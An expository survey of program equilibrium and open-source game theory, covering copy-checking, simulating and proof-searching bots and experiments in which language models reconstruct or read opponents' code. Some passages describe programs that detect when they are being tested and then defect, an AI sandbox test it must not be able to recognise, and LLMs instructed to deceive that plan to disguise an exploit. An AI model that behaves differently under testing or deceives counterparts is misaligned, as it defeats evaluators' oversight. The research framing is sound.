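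To find an equilibrium in Halpern and Pass's basic model, players have to know the complexity of every program on every relevant input, both for themselves and for their opponent. The model can include uncertainty about complexity, but players then need a probability for each possible value, which is still a lot to know about an opponent whose code is hidden. The model also leaves out the work of choosing a program.

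The model can also justify almost any behaviour because, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge, any computable strategies become an equilibrium if the model deducts enough from players' payoffs for switching away from them. To predict an opponent's behaviour, the player therefore needs independent evidence of the size of the opponent's deductions, such as the price of computer time.

### When the players are equally powerful

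A small difference in computing power can also determine whether an equilibrium exists. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) study players who each commit to a repeating pattern of moves before an endless match. A player's "power" is the length of its pattern, and Li and Deng at first assume that each player must use its full length. This limit is closer to the memory limits discussed earlier than to a limit on speed.

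In matching pennies with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, suppose the matcher repeats a pattern of two moves and the evader a pattern of three:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matcher** | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails |
| **Evader** | Heads | Tails | Tails | Heads | Tails | Tails |
| **Winner** | Matcher | Matcher | Evader | Evader | Evader | Matcher |

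Over six rounds, each move in one pattern meets each move in the other exactly once, so each player wins half the time. The matcher could win two thirds of the rounds by always playing tails, a gain of one sixth, while the evader can't gain anything by changing strategy. With patterns of 100 and 101 moves, each split as evenly as possible, either player could gain at most about 0.005. As the patterns get longer, the players get closer to an equilibrium.

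In matching pennies, if both players repeat patterns of 100 moves, each move always meets the same move in the other pattern. One player wins at most half the rounds, but could win them all by choosing the winning reply to each of the other's moves. With patterns of equal length, however long, one player can therefore gain at least one half by switching, so the players don't approach an equilibrium. Li and Deng prove that players can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if their pattern lengths are nearly equal but always differ.

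This result depends on forcing players to use their full power. If they may choose shorter patterns, matching pennies has no equilibrium, whatever the players' maximum lengths. The player with the longer pattern can switch to the other's length and win every round, gaining at least one third of the rounds unless that player already wins more than two thirds. In that case, the other player can reverse every move and gain more than one third.

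Li and Deng interpret an equilibrium as a market without trade and constant switching as trade between AI agents. The comparison is loose, because a player who changes its pattern of heads and tails isn't buying or selling anything. They justify the fixed patterns on the grounds that a language model's weights don't change while it is in use. But the model can respond to earlier moves if they appear in its input. It could then learn an opponent's repeating pattern, whatever its length, and beat it, like the larger machine in Ben-Porath's theorem.

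## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma with code readable, partly readable or hidden

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, players cannot punish a defection later, so they lose the threat that supported cooperation in the repeated game. Readable code can replace that threat, because a program that reads its opponent's code can make its own move depend on what it finds.

### Programs that compare code

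In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term. Preston McAfee had already described the paper's central program in 1984, as had *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988).

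That program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the deviating player earns at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game lasts one round. The program only compares two files, so it always halts.

Tennenholtz shows that the same trick supports any payoffs, equal or unequal, that the players can reach with independent mixed strategies, as long as each player gets at least the minmax payoff, which is 1 here. For example, the agreed program might always cooperate when the first player runs it and cooperate half the time when the second player does. The first player then earns 1.5 on average and the second earns 4, but neither can gain by switching to another program.

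The players also have to agree on the exact text. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that one extra space would make two such programs defect against each other, as would phrasing the rule in one of them as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Looser text checks can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

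### Programs that run each other

A program could instead run the opponent's code and copy its move, but two programs that did this would run each other forever. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids the loop with a program usually called ε-grounded. With a small probability ε, it cooperates regardless of the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, giving it the ε-grounded program's code as input, and copies the move it returns.

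When two of these programs meet, each run either ends the chain of simulations, with probability ε, or simulates the other program. With ε = 0.1, the chain averages ten runs. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it started, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move.

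If ε is too large, the opponent can exploit the program. An opponent that always defects earns 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is more than 3 only if ε is above 1/2. But an opponent that defects with some small probability d can profit at a smaller ε. It randomizes again each time it runs, so it may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. It gains about 2d from real defections and loses about 3(1 − ε)d from simulated ones, so occasional defection pays when ε is above 1/3. At or below 1/3, cooperating is a best response. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 because a lone defector earns only 4 in its version of the game.

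The ε-grounded program ignores how the opponent's code is written, so it can deal even with a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret, as long as it can run the network. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, giving up the 5 it could earn by defecting. Against a program that always defects, it earns 1 − ε on average.

It can fail to terminate with more than two players. A program with two opponents would have to simulate both, and each of those would simulate two more, so for ε below one half the number of simulations grows instead of dying out. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) solve this by having each program first draw a random number T, which it treats as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If T is 0, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates all the programs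 in each of those earlier rounds and responds to the resulting history.

To place a simulated program in an earlier round, the simulating program passes on its own list of random numbers with the first few removed, which makes the simulated program draw a smaller T. No chain of simulations can then be longer than T. The programs would still repeat many of the same simulations, but saving and reusing the results keeps the expected running time finite.

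This design can play any computable strategy for the repeated game, including grim trigger, whereas the original program responds only to the opponent's last simulated move. It also halts against many unfamiliar programs. The opponent may run the other programs only finitely many times, must pass on the random numbers with no more than a fixed number removed, and must not start a new copy of the same match by running itself.

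With a shared source of random numbers, programs of this kind can achieve any payoffs that Tennenholtz's can, as long as each player gets more than the minmax payoff. Without one, they may be unable to coordinate a punishment. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If the first pirate runs off with the gold, he gets 14 pieces instead of 10, unless the other two both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose he runs off 3/4 of the time. Each of the others independently detects this with probability at most 3/4, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and he averages at least 10.75. If they run off too instead of hiring lawyers, he still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot keep all three pirates cooperating in this game, provided the programs don't punish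 by refusing to halt.

### Programs that look for proofs

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit the program by defecting while it cooperates. When two such programs play each other, both cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate, and a short enough proof of it would make them do so. The limit on proof length ensures that the program eventually moves, but it can also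 prevent the program from proving obvious facts. A related program defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. If k is 10, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof doesn't fit in ten characters.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) adds a second test to exploit opponents that always cooperate. Its program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The table shows what each program does.

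| Opponent | Copy-only program | ε-grounded program | Proof-searching program | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Copy with an extra space** | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Always cooperates** | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Always defects** | Defects | Defects with probability 1 − ε | Defects | Defects |

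Oesterheld proves that the last three programs also cooperate with one another if PrudentBot is changed slightly. The ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects, so PrudentBot must check that its opponent defects against such a program with high probability instead of with certainty.

### When neither program can read the other

If the code is hidden, these programs cannot compare it, run it or prove anything about it. The opponent's move can depend on its own code and coin flips, but not on what the player submitted, so the opponent cooperates with the same probability r whatever the player does. Defecting therefore earns 1 + r more than cooperating, as in the ordinary game.

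Suppose a simplicity prior assigns 90% probability to an opponent that always cooperates and 10% to one that always defects. Defecting then earns 4.6 on average and cooperating earns 2.7. If the probabilities are reversed, the averages are 1.4 and 0.3. A limit on the opponent's memory, running time or code length may change the player's estimate of r, but defection remains the best response. The player therefore needs no belief about the opponent to choose, whereas in the halting game the player needed to know whether G was likely to halt.

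### When the opponent may be able to read the player

Suppose the player can't read the opponent's code. With probability q, the opponent reads the player's code and copies its move. Otherwise, the opponent defects.

| | Opponent reads and mirrors (probability q) | Opponent defects (probability 1 − q) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3q |
| **Player defects** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

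The player does better by cooperating when q exceeds 1/3. If an opponent that can't read cooperates with probability r instead of always defecting, the threshold rises to (1 + r)/(3 + r), which reaches one half when r is 1. It rises because the player gains more by defecting against an opponent that can't read when that opponent is more likely to cooperate.

If the opponent always reads the player's code but predicts the wrong move with probability m, cooperating earns 3(1 − m) and defecting earns 1 + 4m. Cooperating is then better only if m is below 2/7, or about 29%.

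Mirroring has to be part of the opponent's program. An opponent that saw the player's move and then chose its best reply would defect whether the player cooperated or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens on different days. The farmer whose corn ripens later won't help the other, because he expects no help in return once the other's harvest is done.

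The opponent's author also needs a reason to submit a mirroring program. If the player can't read the opponent's program, one that always defects earns 5 against a cooperator, while one that mirrors earns only 3. One-way reading therefore doesn't support cooperation in equilibrium. A player who thinks q is above 1/3 must believe that the author had another reason to write a mirroring program, such as expecting it to meet players who could read it.

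Partial reading can support cooperation if both programs can read each other. Suppose each program can read the other with probability s, decided afresh in every run. If it can read the other program, it runs it and copies the result. Otherwise it cooperates. This is the ε-grounded program with ε = 1 − s, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if s is at least 2/3 but below 1.

Another argument supports cooperating when neither player can read the other's code. Barasz and colleagues trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote Howard's version, in which two equally rational players must reach the same answer, just as two good students do when given the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". The premise can be literally true of programs, since both players may be running copies of the same one. If a player treats its own choice as evidence of what a copy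 will choose, and expects every other opponent to defect, the calculation is the same as before, and cooperation has the higher expected payoff when the opponent is more than 1/3 likely to be a copy. But submitting a different program wouldn't change the code the other player has already submitted, so the dominance argument for defection still applies. The disagreement is about whether such evidence should count in a decision, and learning more about the opponent's code wouldn't settle it.

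### Paying to simulate the opponent

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a player who can pay to learn the opponent's move and then makes the best reply to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, paying would be a waste, because defecting is the best reply to both moves. Simulation is more useful in a game where the player wants to cooperate with a trustworthy opponent.

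In their example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes $150,000, including all of Alice's savings. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank. With simulation, she can pay $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox, where it either can't tell that it is being tested or can't change its behavior in response.

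In one kind of equilibrium, the company still defects with high probability and Alice walks away without testing. In the other, the company defects 7% of the time. If Alice trusts it without testing, she loses an average of $7,000 in savings, which is what a test costs. She tests with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the company without testing, so defecting earns the company an average of 150,000/6 = $25,000, the same as cooperating. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

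If the price of a test fell to $1,000, Alice would test just as often, but the company would defect only 1% of the time. Alice's testing rate has to keep the company indifferent between its two moves, and the price of the test doesn't affect the company's payoffs.

Simulation can also prevent cooperation. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100, and the first partner then protects their share with a four-letter password. Guessing the password isn't worth the risk to the other, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a failed attempt leads to jail. But if the other can easily simulate how the first partner chooses the password, they will steal the money. The first partner therefore refuses to start the business, and both end up worse off.

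These results assume the simulation is accurate. Kovařík and colleagues note that a company might share fake code or change the code after sharing it.

### When being predictable is an advantage

Seeing the opponent's code can also hurt a player. The LessWrong post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a bargaining game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and a program each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The program can simulate the human perfectly. The human reasons that the program will foresee whatever they write and make the best reply, so they write 9. The program predicts this and writes 1.

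The human can't simulate the program and only needs to believe, correctly, that it will give in. Commenters on the post compare this to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly can't swerve wins against anyone who sees this and wants to survive. In the bargaining game, the program's simulation makes the human's choice visible.

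But this works only if the human is right about the program. Suppose the human thinks it will give in with probability y and will otherwise write 5 whatever the human writes. Writing 9 earns the human 9y on average and writing 5 earns 5 for certain, so writing 9 is better only if y is above 5/9. A program with a reputation for refusing unequal splits could therefore get 5 from the same human, even though it reads them just as well.

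The post also considers a smaller version in which the numbers must add up to 3 or less. Choosing 1 earns $1 whether the other player chooses 1 or 2. Choosing 2 earns $2 if the other player correctly predicts this and chooses 1, and nothing if the prediction is wrong. Choosing 2 is therefore better whenever the prediction is right more than half the time. The post calls this a form of the prisoner's dilemma, but a commenter rightly objects that the best reply to an opponent who chooses 2 is to choose 1, whereas cooperating with a defector is never the best reply in the prisoner's dilemma.

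If the opponent's program is fixed, or its author doesn't know that the player can read it, reading can't lower the player's best expected payoff, because the player can ignore what it learns. Reading can hurt the player when the opponent knows about it and chooses its program accordingly. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which free, optional simulation creates a new equilibrium where the simulator earns 1 instead of 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player gains from reading only if the opponent expects that player to reward cooperation.

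### Tests that the opponent can detect

A 2026 LessWrong post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, tries to avoid long chains of simulation by testing whether the opponent is "nice", meaning it won't defect against a program it predicts will cooperate. The first test runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates. If the opponent cooperates in that run, the tester cooperates with the opponent. The ε-grounded program passes quickly because it either cooperates at once or copies the move of the program that always cooperates.

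A hostile program can also pass the test. It first runs the code it has been given, without supplying an opponent. In the test, that code is a program that always cooperates. It still cooperates because it never looks at its opponent, so the hostile program cooperates too. In the real game, the code is the tester itself, which crashes because it has no opponent to run, and the hostile program then defects.

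The post concludes that an opponent can always detect when it is being tested against a program that ignores its opponent. The ε-grounded program avoids this weakness by giving the simulated opponent the same input it would get in the real game. Cooper and colleagues likewise arrange the random numbers so that a simulated program can't determine how many rounds follow its own.

The second test edits the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of the tester with "cooperate", and checks whether the edited program can still defect. At first, the test also replaced simulations of the tester against other programs. A hostile program could exploit this by cooperating only if the tester cooperated with a program that always defects. The edit made that condition true, so the hostile program would pass the test and then defect in the real game, where the condition would be false. Replacing only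 simulations of the tester against the opponent itself fixes this, but the rules would also have to stop opponents from disguising those simulations.

Two problems remain even if the editing works. Two copies of the tester defect against each other, because neither directly simulates its opponent and the editor has nothing to replace. The tester can also approve an opponent that then defects because it runs out of time. The post's example, BudgetBot, simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result if there is one, and otherwise defects. Once the editor replaces the simulation, BudgetBot always cooperates, so the tester approves it. In the real game, analysing the tester's code may take BudgetBot more than a second, in which case it defects.

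A program that always cooperates would earn 3 from BudgetBot, because BudgetBot can run it almost instantly. Against an opponent with a short time limit, being quick to simulate may matter more than being good at detecting exploitation. But the same program earns 0 if the opponent always defects. If those are the only two possible opponents, the earlier calculation applies, and the player should submit the cooperating program only if BudgetBot is more than 1/3 likely.

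## Recovering an opponent's code from its play: experiments with language models

A player who can't read the opponent's program may still be able to reconstruct it from its moves. In theory this can take a very long time, as with the password machine described earlier, but a programmer who only wants to win has little reason to write a program like that.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested how well language models can reconstruct more ordinary programs. A model watches a hidden program play a game, runs experiments on it, and then submits a program meant to make the same moves.

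### The hidden programs

The programs come from *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which language models compete over several rounds to write the best program for a game. Rahmani and colleagues collected about 15,000 of them, removed broken programs and near-copies, and kept 40 for each of five games. They then played each game's 40 programs against one another and chose the 15 strongest as targets, 75 in all.

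| Game | What the program decides | Lines of code (shortest, median, longest) |
|---|---|---|
| **BattleSnake** | Which way a snake moves on a grid | 139, 234, 443 |
| **Halite** | An order for each cell it owns on a map | 49, 86, 195 |
| **Poker** | Whether to fold, check, call or raise, and by how much | 85, 227, 359 |
| **RoboCode** | How a tank drives, turns and fires | 49, 125, 442 |
| **RobotRumble** | Where each of its robots moves or attacks | 29, 74, 245 |

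Choosing the strongest programs excluded the very simplest ones, such as a poker program that always folds.

### Designing experiments

Each attempt lasts five rounds. In each round, the model receives 20 new games between the target and other programs from the same 40, along with a list of positions where its current program would have made a different move from the target. It then has 30 steps to analyse the games and edit its program.

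The model can also write up to five "probes" a round, which are opponents designed to reveal something about the target. The model can't place the target in a chosen position and observe its move, so the probe has to steer the game to that position. A test defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma serves the same purpose.

In one BattleSnake attempt, GPT-5 wrote a probe that chose among safe moves in a fixed order, to make the target's preferences easier to see. Its working hypothesis was that the target headed for food, but it then found a position where the target went up although this rule predicted left. GPT-5 looked for positions where both a vertical and a horizontal move would bring the snake closer to food. It inferred that the target avoids unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and breaks ties in favor of vertical moves. It wrote this rule as code and planned to check it against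 the next round's games.

Weaker models designed less useful experiments. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, often submitted a probe that did nothing.

### How close the copies came

Rahmani and colleagues score a copy by comparing its moves with the target's in positions from the target's games. The distance between two moves runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). In BattleSnake, any difference counts as 1, while in poker the distance also depends on the size of a bet. If the target has 1,000 chips and raises by 100, a copy that raises by 90 is at a distance of about 0.015, one that calls is at 0.67, and one that folds is at 1.

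The main score is

recovery = 1 − (lowest average distance in any round) / (average distance of the starting program).

All models start from the same simple program for each game. A model that reduces the distance from 0.50 to 0.15 has therefore recovered 70%. This formula slightly overstates recovery, because models often made a good copy worse by editing it. Depending on the model, between 16% and 55% of attempts ended with a worse program than an earlier round had produced.

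With the standard tools, GPT-5 had the highest recovery of the twelve models, at 71.9%, and GPT-oss-120b had the lowest, at 33.8%. The table gives the average remaining distances for some of the models. The "copy" in the first column is the closest of five other programs drawn at random from the 40. The last column shows GPT-5.5 with a different coding tool, Codex, and more time to reason.

| Game | Closest of five random programs | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek v4 Pro | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.5 (Codex) |
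|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BattleSnake** | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| **Halite** | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| **Poker** | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| **RoboCode** | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| **RobotRumble** | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

In RoboCode, three of the five models did worse than the random draw. The programs in that game behave so similarly that knowing the field, as Li did in the rerun of Axelrod's tournament, would have helped these three models more than studying the individual opponent did. In the other four games, studying the opponent was clearly better.

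Extra reasoning helped. GPT-5.5's average distance fell from 0.15 with the standard tools to 0.12 with Codex, and to 0.08 with Codex and more reasoning, a recovery of 83%. How much a player can learn about a hidden program therefore depends on the player's own computing limits as well as the opponent's.

Rahmani and colleagues ran four models with and without probes, and the probes reduced the distance by an average of only 0.013. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved the most, by 0.052, while GPT-5.4-mini's distance in BattleSnake rose from 0.21 to 0.32 with probes. A probe can fail because its code is broken, and designing one uses steps that the model could have devoted to the 20 games it already had.

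Small differences between models may be due to chance. Rahmani and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B five times on every target to see whether the same targets were difficult each time. The difficulty rankings agreed closely in BattleSnake and poker (average correlations of 0.88 and 0.84) but not in RoboCode, RobotRumble or Halite (0.32, 0.23 and 0.14). The other models had only one attempt at each target.

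Even a good copy can't predict very far ahead. At a distance of 0.15, GPT-5's BattleSnake programs chose the wrong move in about one in seven positions. If these errors were independent, a copy would have only a 20% chance of predicting ten moves in a row.

### Does knowing the code help a player win?

Rahmani and colleagues also ran a tournament to test whether an imperfect copy is still useful. Five language models each acted as a challenger and wrote a program to beat a fixed target over five rounds of 30 games. The challenger saw the results after each round and could revise its program.

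Each challenger faced 20 targets, five in each game except poker, under three conditions. It received only the rules of the game, the rules and a recovered copy of the target's code, or the rules and the true code. The 20 targets were those whose code had been recovered best in the earlier experiment, so a typical recovered copy would probably be less useful.

On average, all five challengers won most often with the true code, less often with the recovered code, and least often with only the rules. For GPT-5, the strongest challenger, the three averages were nearly the same. The true code gave it a large advantage in the first round, but this shrank towards zero as GPT-5 learned to beat the targets from the results alone. For DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, the advantage lasted because they barely improved from round to round without the code.

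The code also tended to help most against targets that a challenger had trouble beating without it. For the true code, the correlation between a challenger's rules-only win rate and its gain ranged from −0.41 for GPT-5 to −0.81 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the gain is the win rate with the code minus the rules-only win rate. Bad luck in the rules-only games therefore inflates the gain, and a challenger that already wins 90% of its games without the code can't gain more than 10 percentage points.

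Rahmani and colleagues treat the results with the true code as an upper bound, but a challenger given that code could probably do better. The instructions told challengers to write a robust program first and warned them against fragile exploits. That advice is sensible when the code might be slightly wrong, but a best response to a known program that never changes doesn't need to be robust.

The size of the experiment is also unclear. Five challengers, three conditions, 20 targets and three repeats would make 900 tournaments, but the paper gives the total as 540 in one place and 720 in another.

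### What these tests say about assuming a simple program

The targets are simple in that they are short and were written for well-known games. The models did well partly because they could guess what such programs might contain. GPT-5, for example, could think of a snake that heads for food without searching through every short program.

This differs from the simplicity prior, which favours short programs whatever they do. Rahmani and colleagues tried one method with an explicit preference for short code. The model writes five candidate programs separately, and the method selects the one with the highest score:

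score = −10 × (average distance) − 0.01 × (lines of code / 100).

An extra 100 lines lowers the score as much as an increase of 0.001 in distance. Treated as a prior, this penalty reduces a program's weight by about 1% for every 100 lines, whereas the simplicity prior halves the weight for every extra bit. The penalty therefore does little more than break ties. GPT-5's average distance was 0.23 with this method, compared with 0.15 with the main method. But the model had only one round of games to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about whether a stronger preference for short programs would help.

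Rahmani and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between how strong a target was and how hard its code was to recover. This suggests that a program can play well without being hard to understand, but all the targets came from the top 15 of 40, so their strengths didn't vary much.

Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that the targets don't adapt from one game to the next, hide their strategy or react to probes. An opponent that looks simple for ten rounds and then switches strategy would be a much harder test, as would one that detects a probe and behaves differently.

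The score also covers only positions that came up in play. Suppose the target were grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and none of its opponents ever defected. A program that always cooperates would get a perfect score as a copy, even though the best response to it is to always defect, which grim trigger would punish.

### When models can read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the opponent's code, as in the program games of the previous section. They first tested whether models could understand the code. A model read one of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates.

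The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 88.0% when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed comments and class names such as "TitForTat", and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. It was therefore doing more than recognising familiar names. Models that don't reason by default did much better when told to think step by step. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original programs.

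Models made more mistakes about the 85 programs that use random numbers. Some of those questions have no reliable answer. For example, a program that defects at random in 7% of rounds has about a 48% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. For the other 154 programs, a player could always get the right answer by running the code for ten rounds.

The question also leaves out how a program reacts to a defection, so the answer is "yes" for tit for tat, grim trigger and a program that always cooperates.

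In a second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 played each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program for a ten-round match after reading the program the other had used in the previous stage. During the match, the programs could read each other's current code. Some copies had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive the opponent if that would help. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player who takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1 point, and the other loses 2.

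The programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still reacted to each other by rewriting their programs between stages. GPT-4o, as a judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became shorter and simpler over time, and many ended up close to tit for tat. In the Coin Game, they became more complex.

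In a Coin Game, one deceptive model used code it had read to predict its opponent's moves. By the ninth stage, it had identified the opponent's fixed rule for choosing which coin to chase. It copied the rule into its own program, which tried each possible move, predicted the opponent's reply and picked the move with the best result. The model's plan also called for disguising this as an ordinary coin-chasing program. But the program used the opponent's code from the previous stage and never checked the current version, so its predictions could fail if the opponent had changed its rule, a risk that RevengeBench's challengers did not face.

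Models instructed to deceive did not score much higher than their opponents, although all three types of model generally scored highest against the cooperative type.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models, which had not agreed on a text beforehand, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. This is a looser version of Tennenholtz's copy-only program. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat, which could produce the same result even if the programs never compared code.

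Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the models may have learned about prisoner's dilemma strategies from their training data, and that real opponents rarely reveal all their code.

### Keeping a belief about the opponent

*EpiAgent* (2026) trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to guess its opponent's private information, rather than its program, before each move. The most important item is the opponent's "persona", a style of play that the game secretly assigns to each player. There are three possible personas in a bargaining game and four in a version of Kuhn poker, a very small form of poker. The poker match has five rounds, and players get new cards each round but keep the same personas.

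During training, the model plays against itself. The reward for a guess is the logarithm of the probability that the guess gave to what happened next, adjusted for the length of the text. Training never reveals whether the guess was right, but the reward favours guesses that make the opponent's behaviour more probable, much as Bayes' rule does. The training alternates between improving the guesses and improving the moves based on them.

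To test whether the guesses matter, the researchers replaced them with either a random persona or the true one. The table shows the model's average reward against an opponent that reasons before each move but has not had this training.

| Game and role | Random persona | Model's own guess | True persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining, first player** | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| **Bargaining, second player** | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
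| **Kuhn poker, first player** | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |
| **Kuhn poker, second player** | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |

In three of the four rows, the model's own guesses provided 72% to 80% of the improvement that the true persona did, but in the other row they provided only 23%. The baseline, a random persona, is usually wrong and may mislead the model, so these gains are probably larger than they would be over having no belief at all.

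The researchers also trained a version that made no explicit guesses. Playing first, and counting only games without illegal moves, it averaged 0.041 in bargaining and −0.026 in Kuhn poker, compared with 0.092 and 0.042 for *EpiAgent*. Leaving out games with illegal moves makes this comparison fairer, because an illegal move ended the game with a penalty of 3 points.

*EpiAgent*'s task is much easier than recovering a program. The true persona is always on the model's list of three or four options. The opponents also use the same underlying language model as *EpiAgent*, which makes it unusually well placed to predict how each persona will behave. And because the opponent keeps its persona throughout, the model never has to revise a correct identification.
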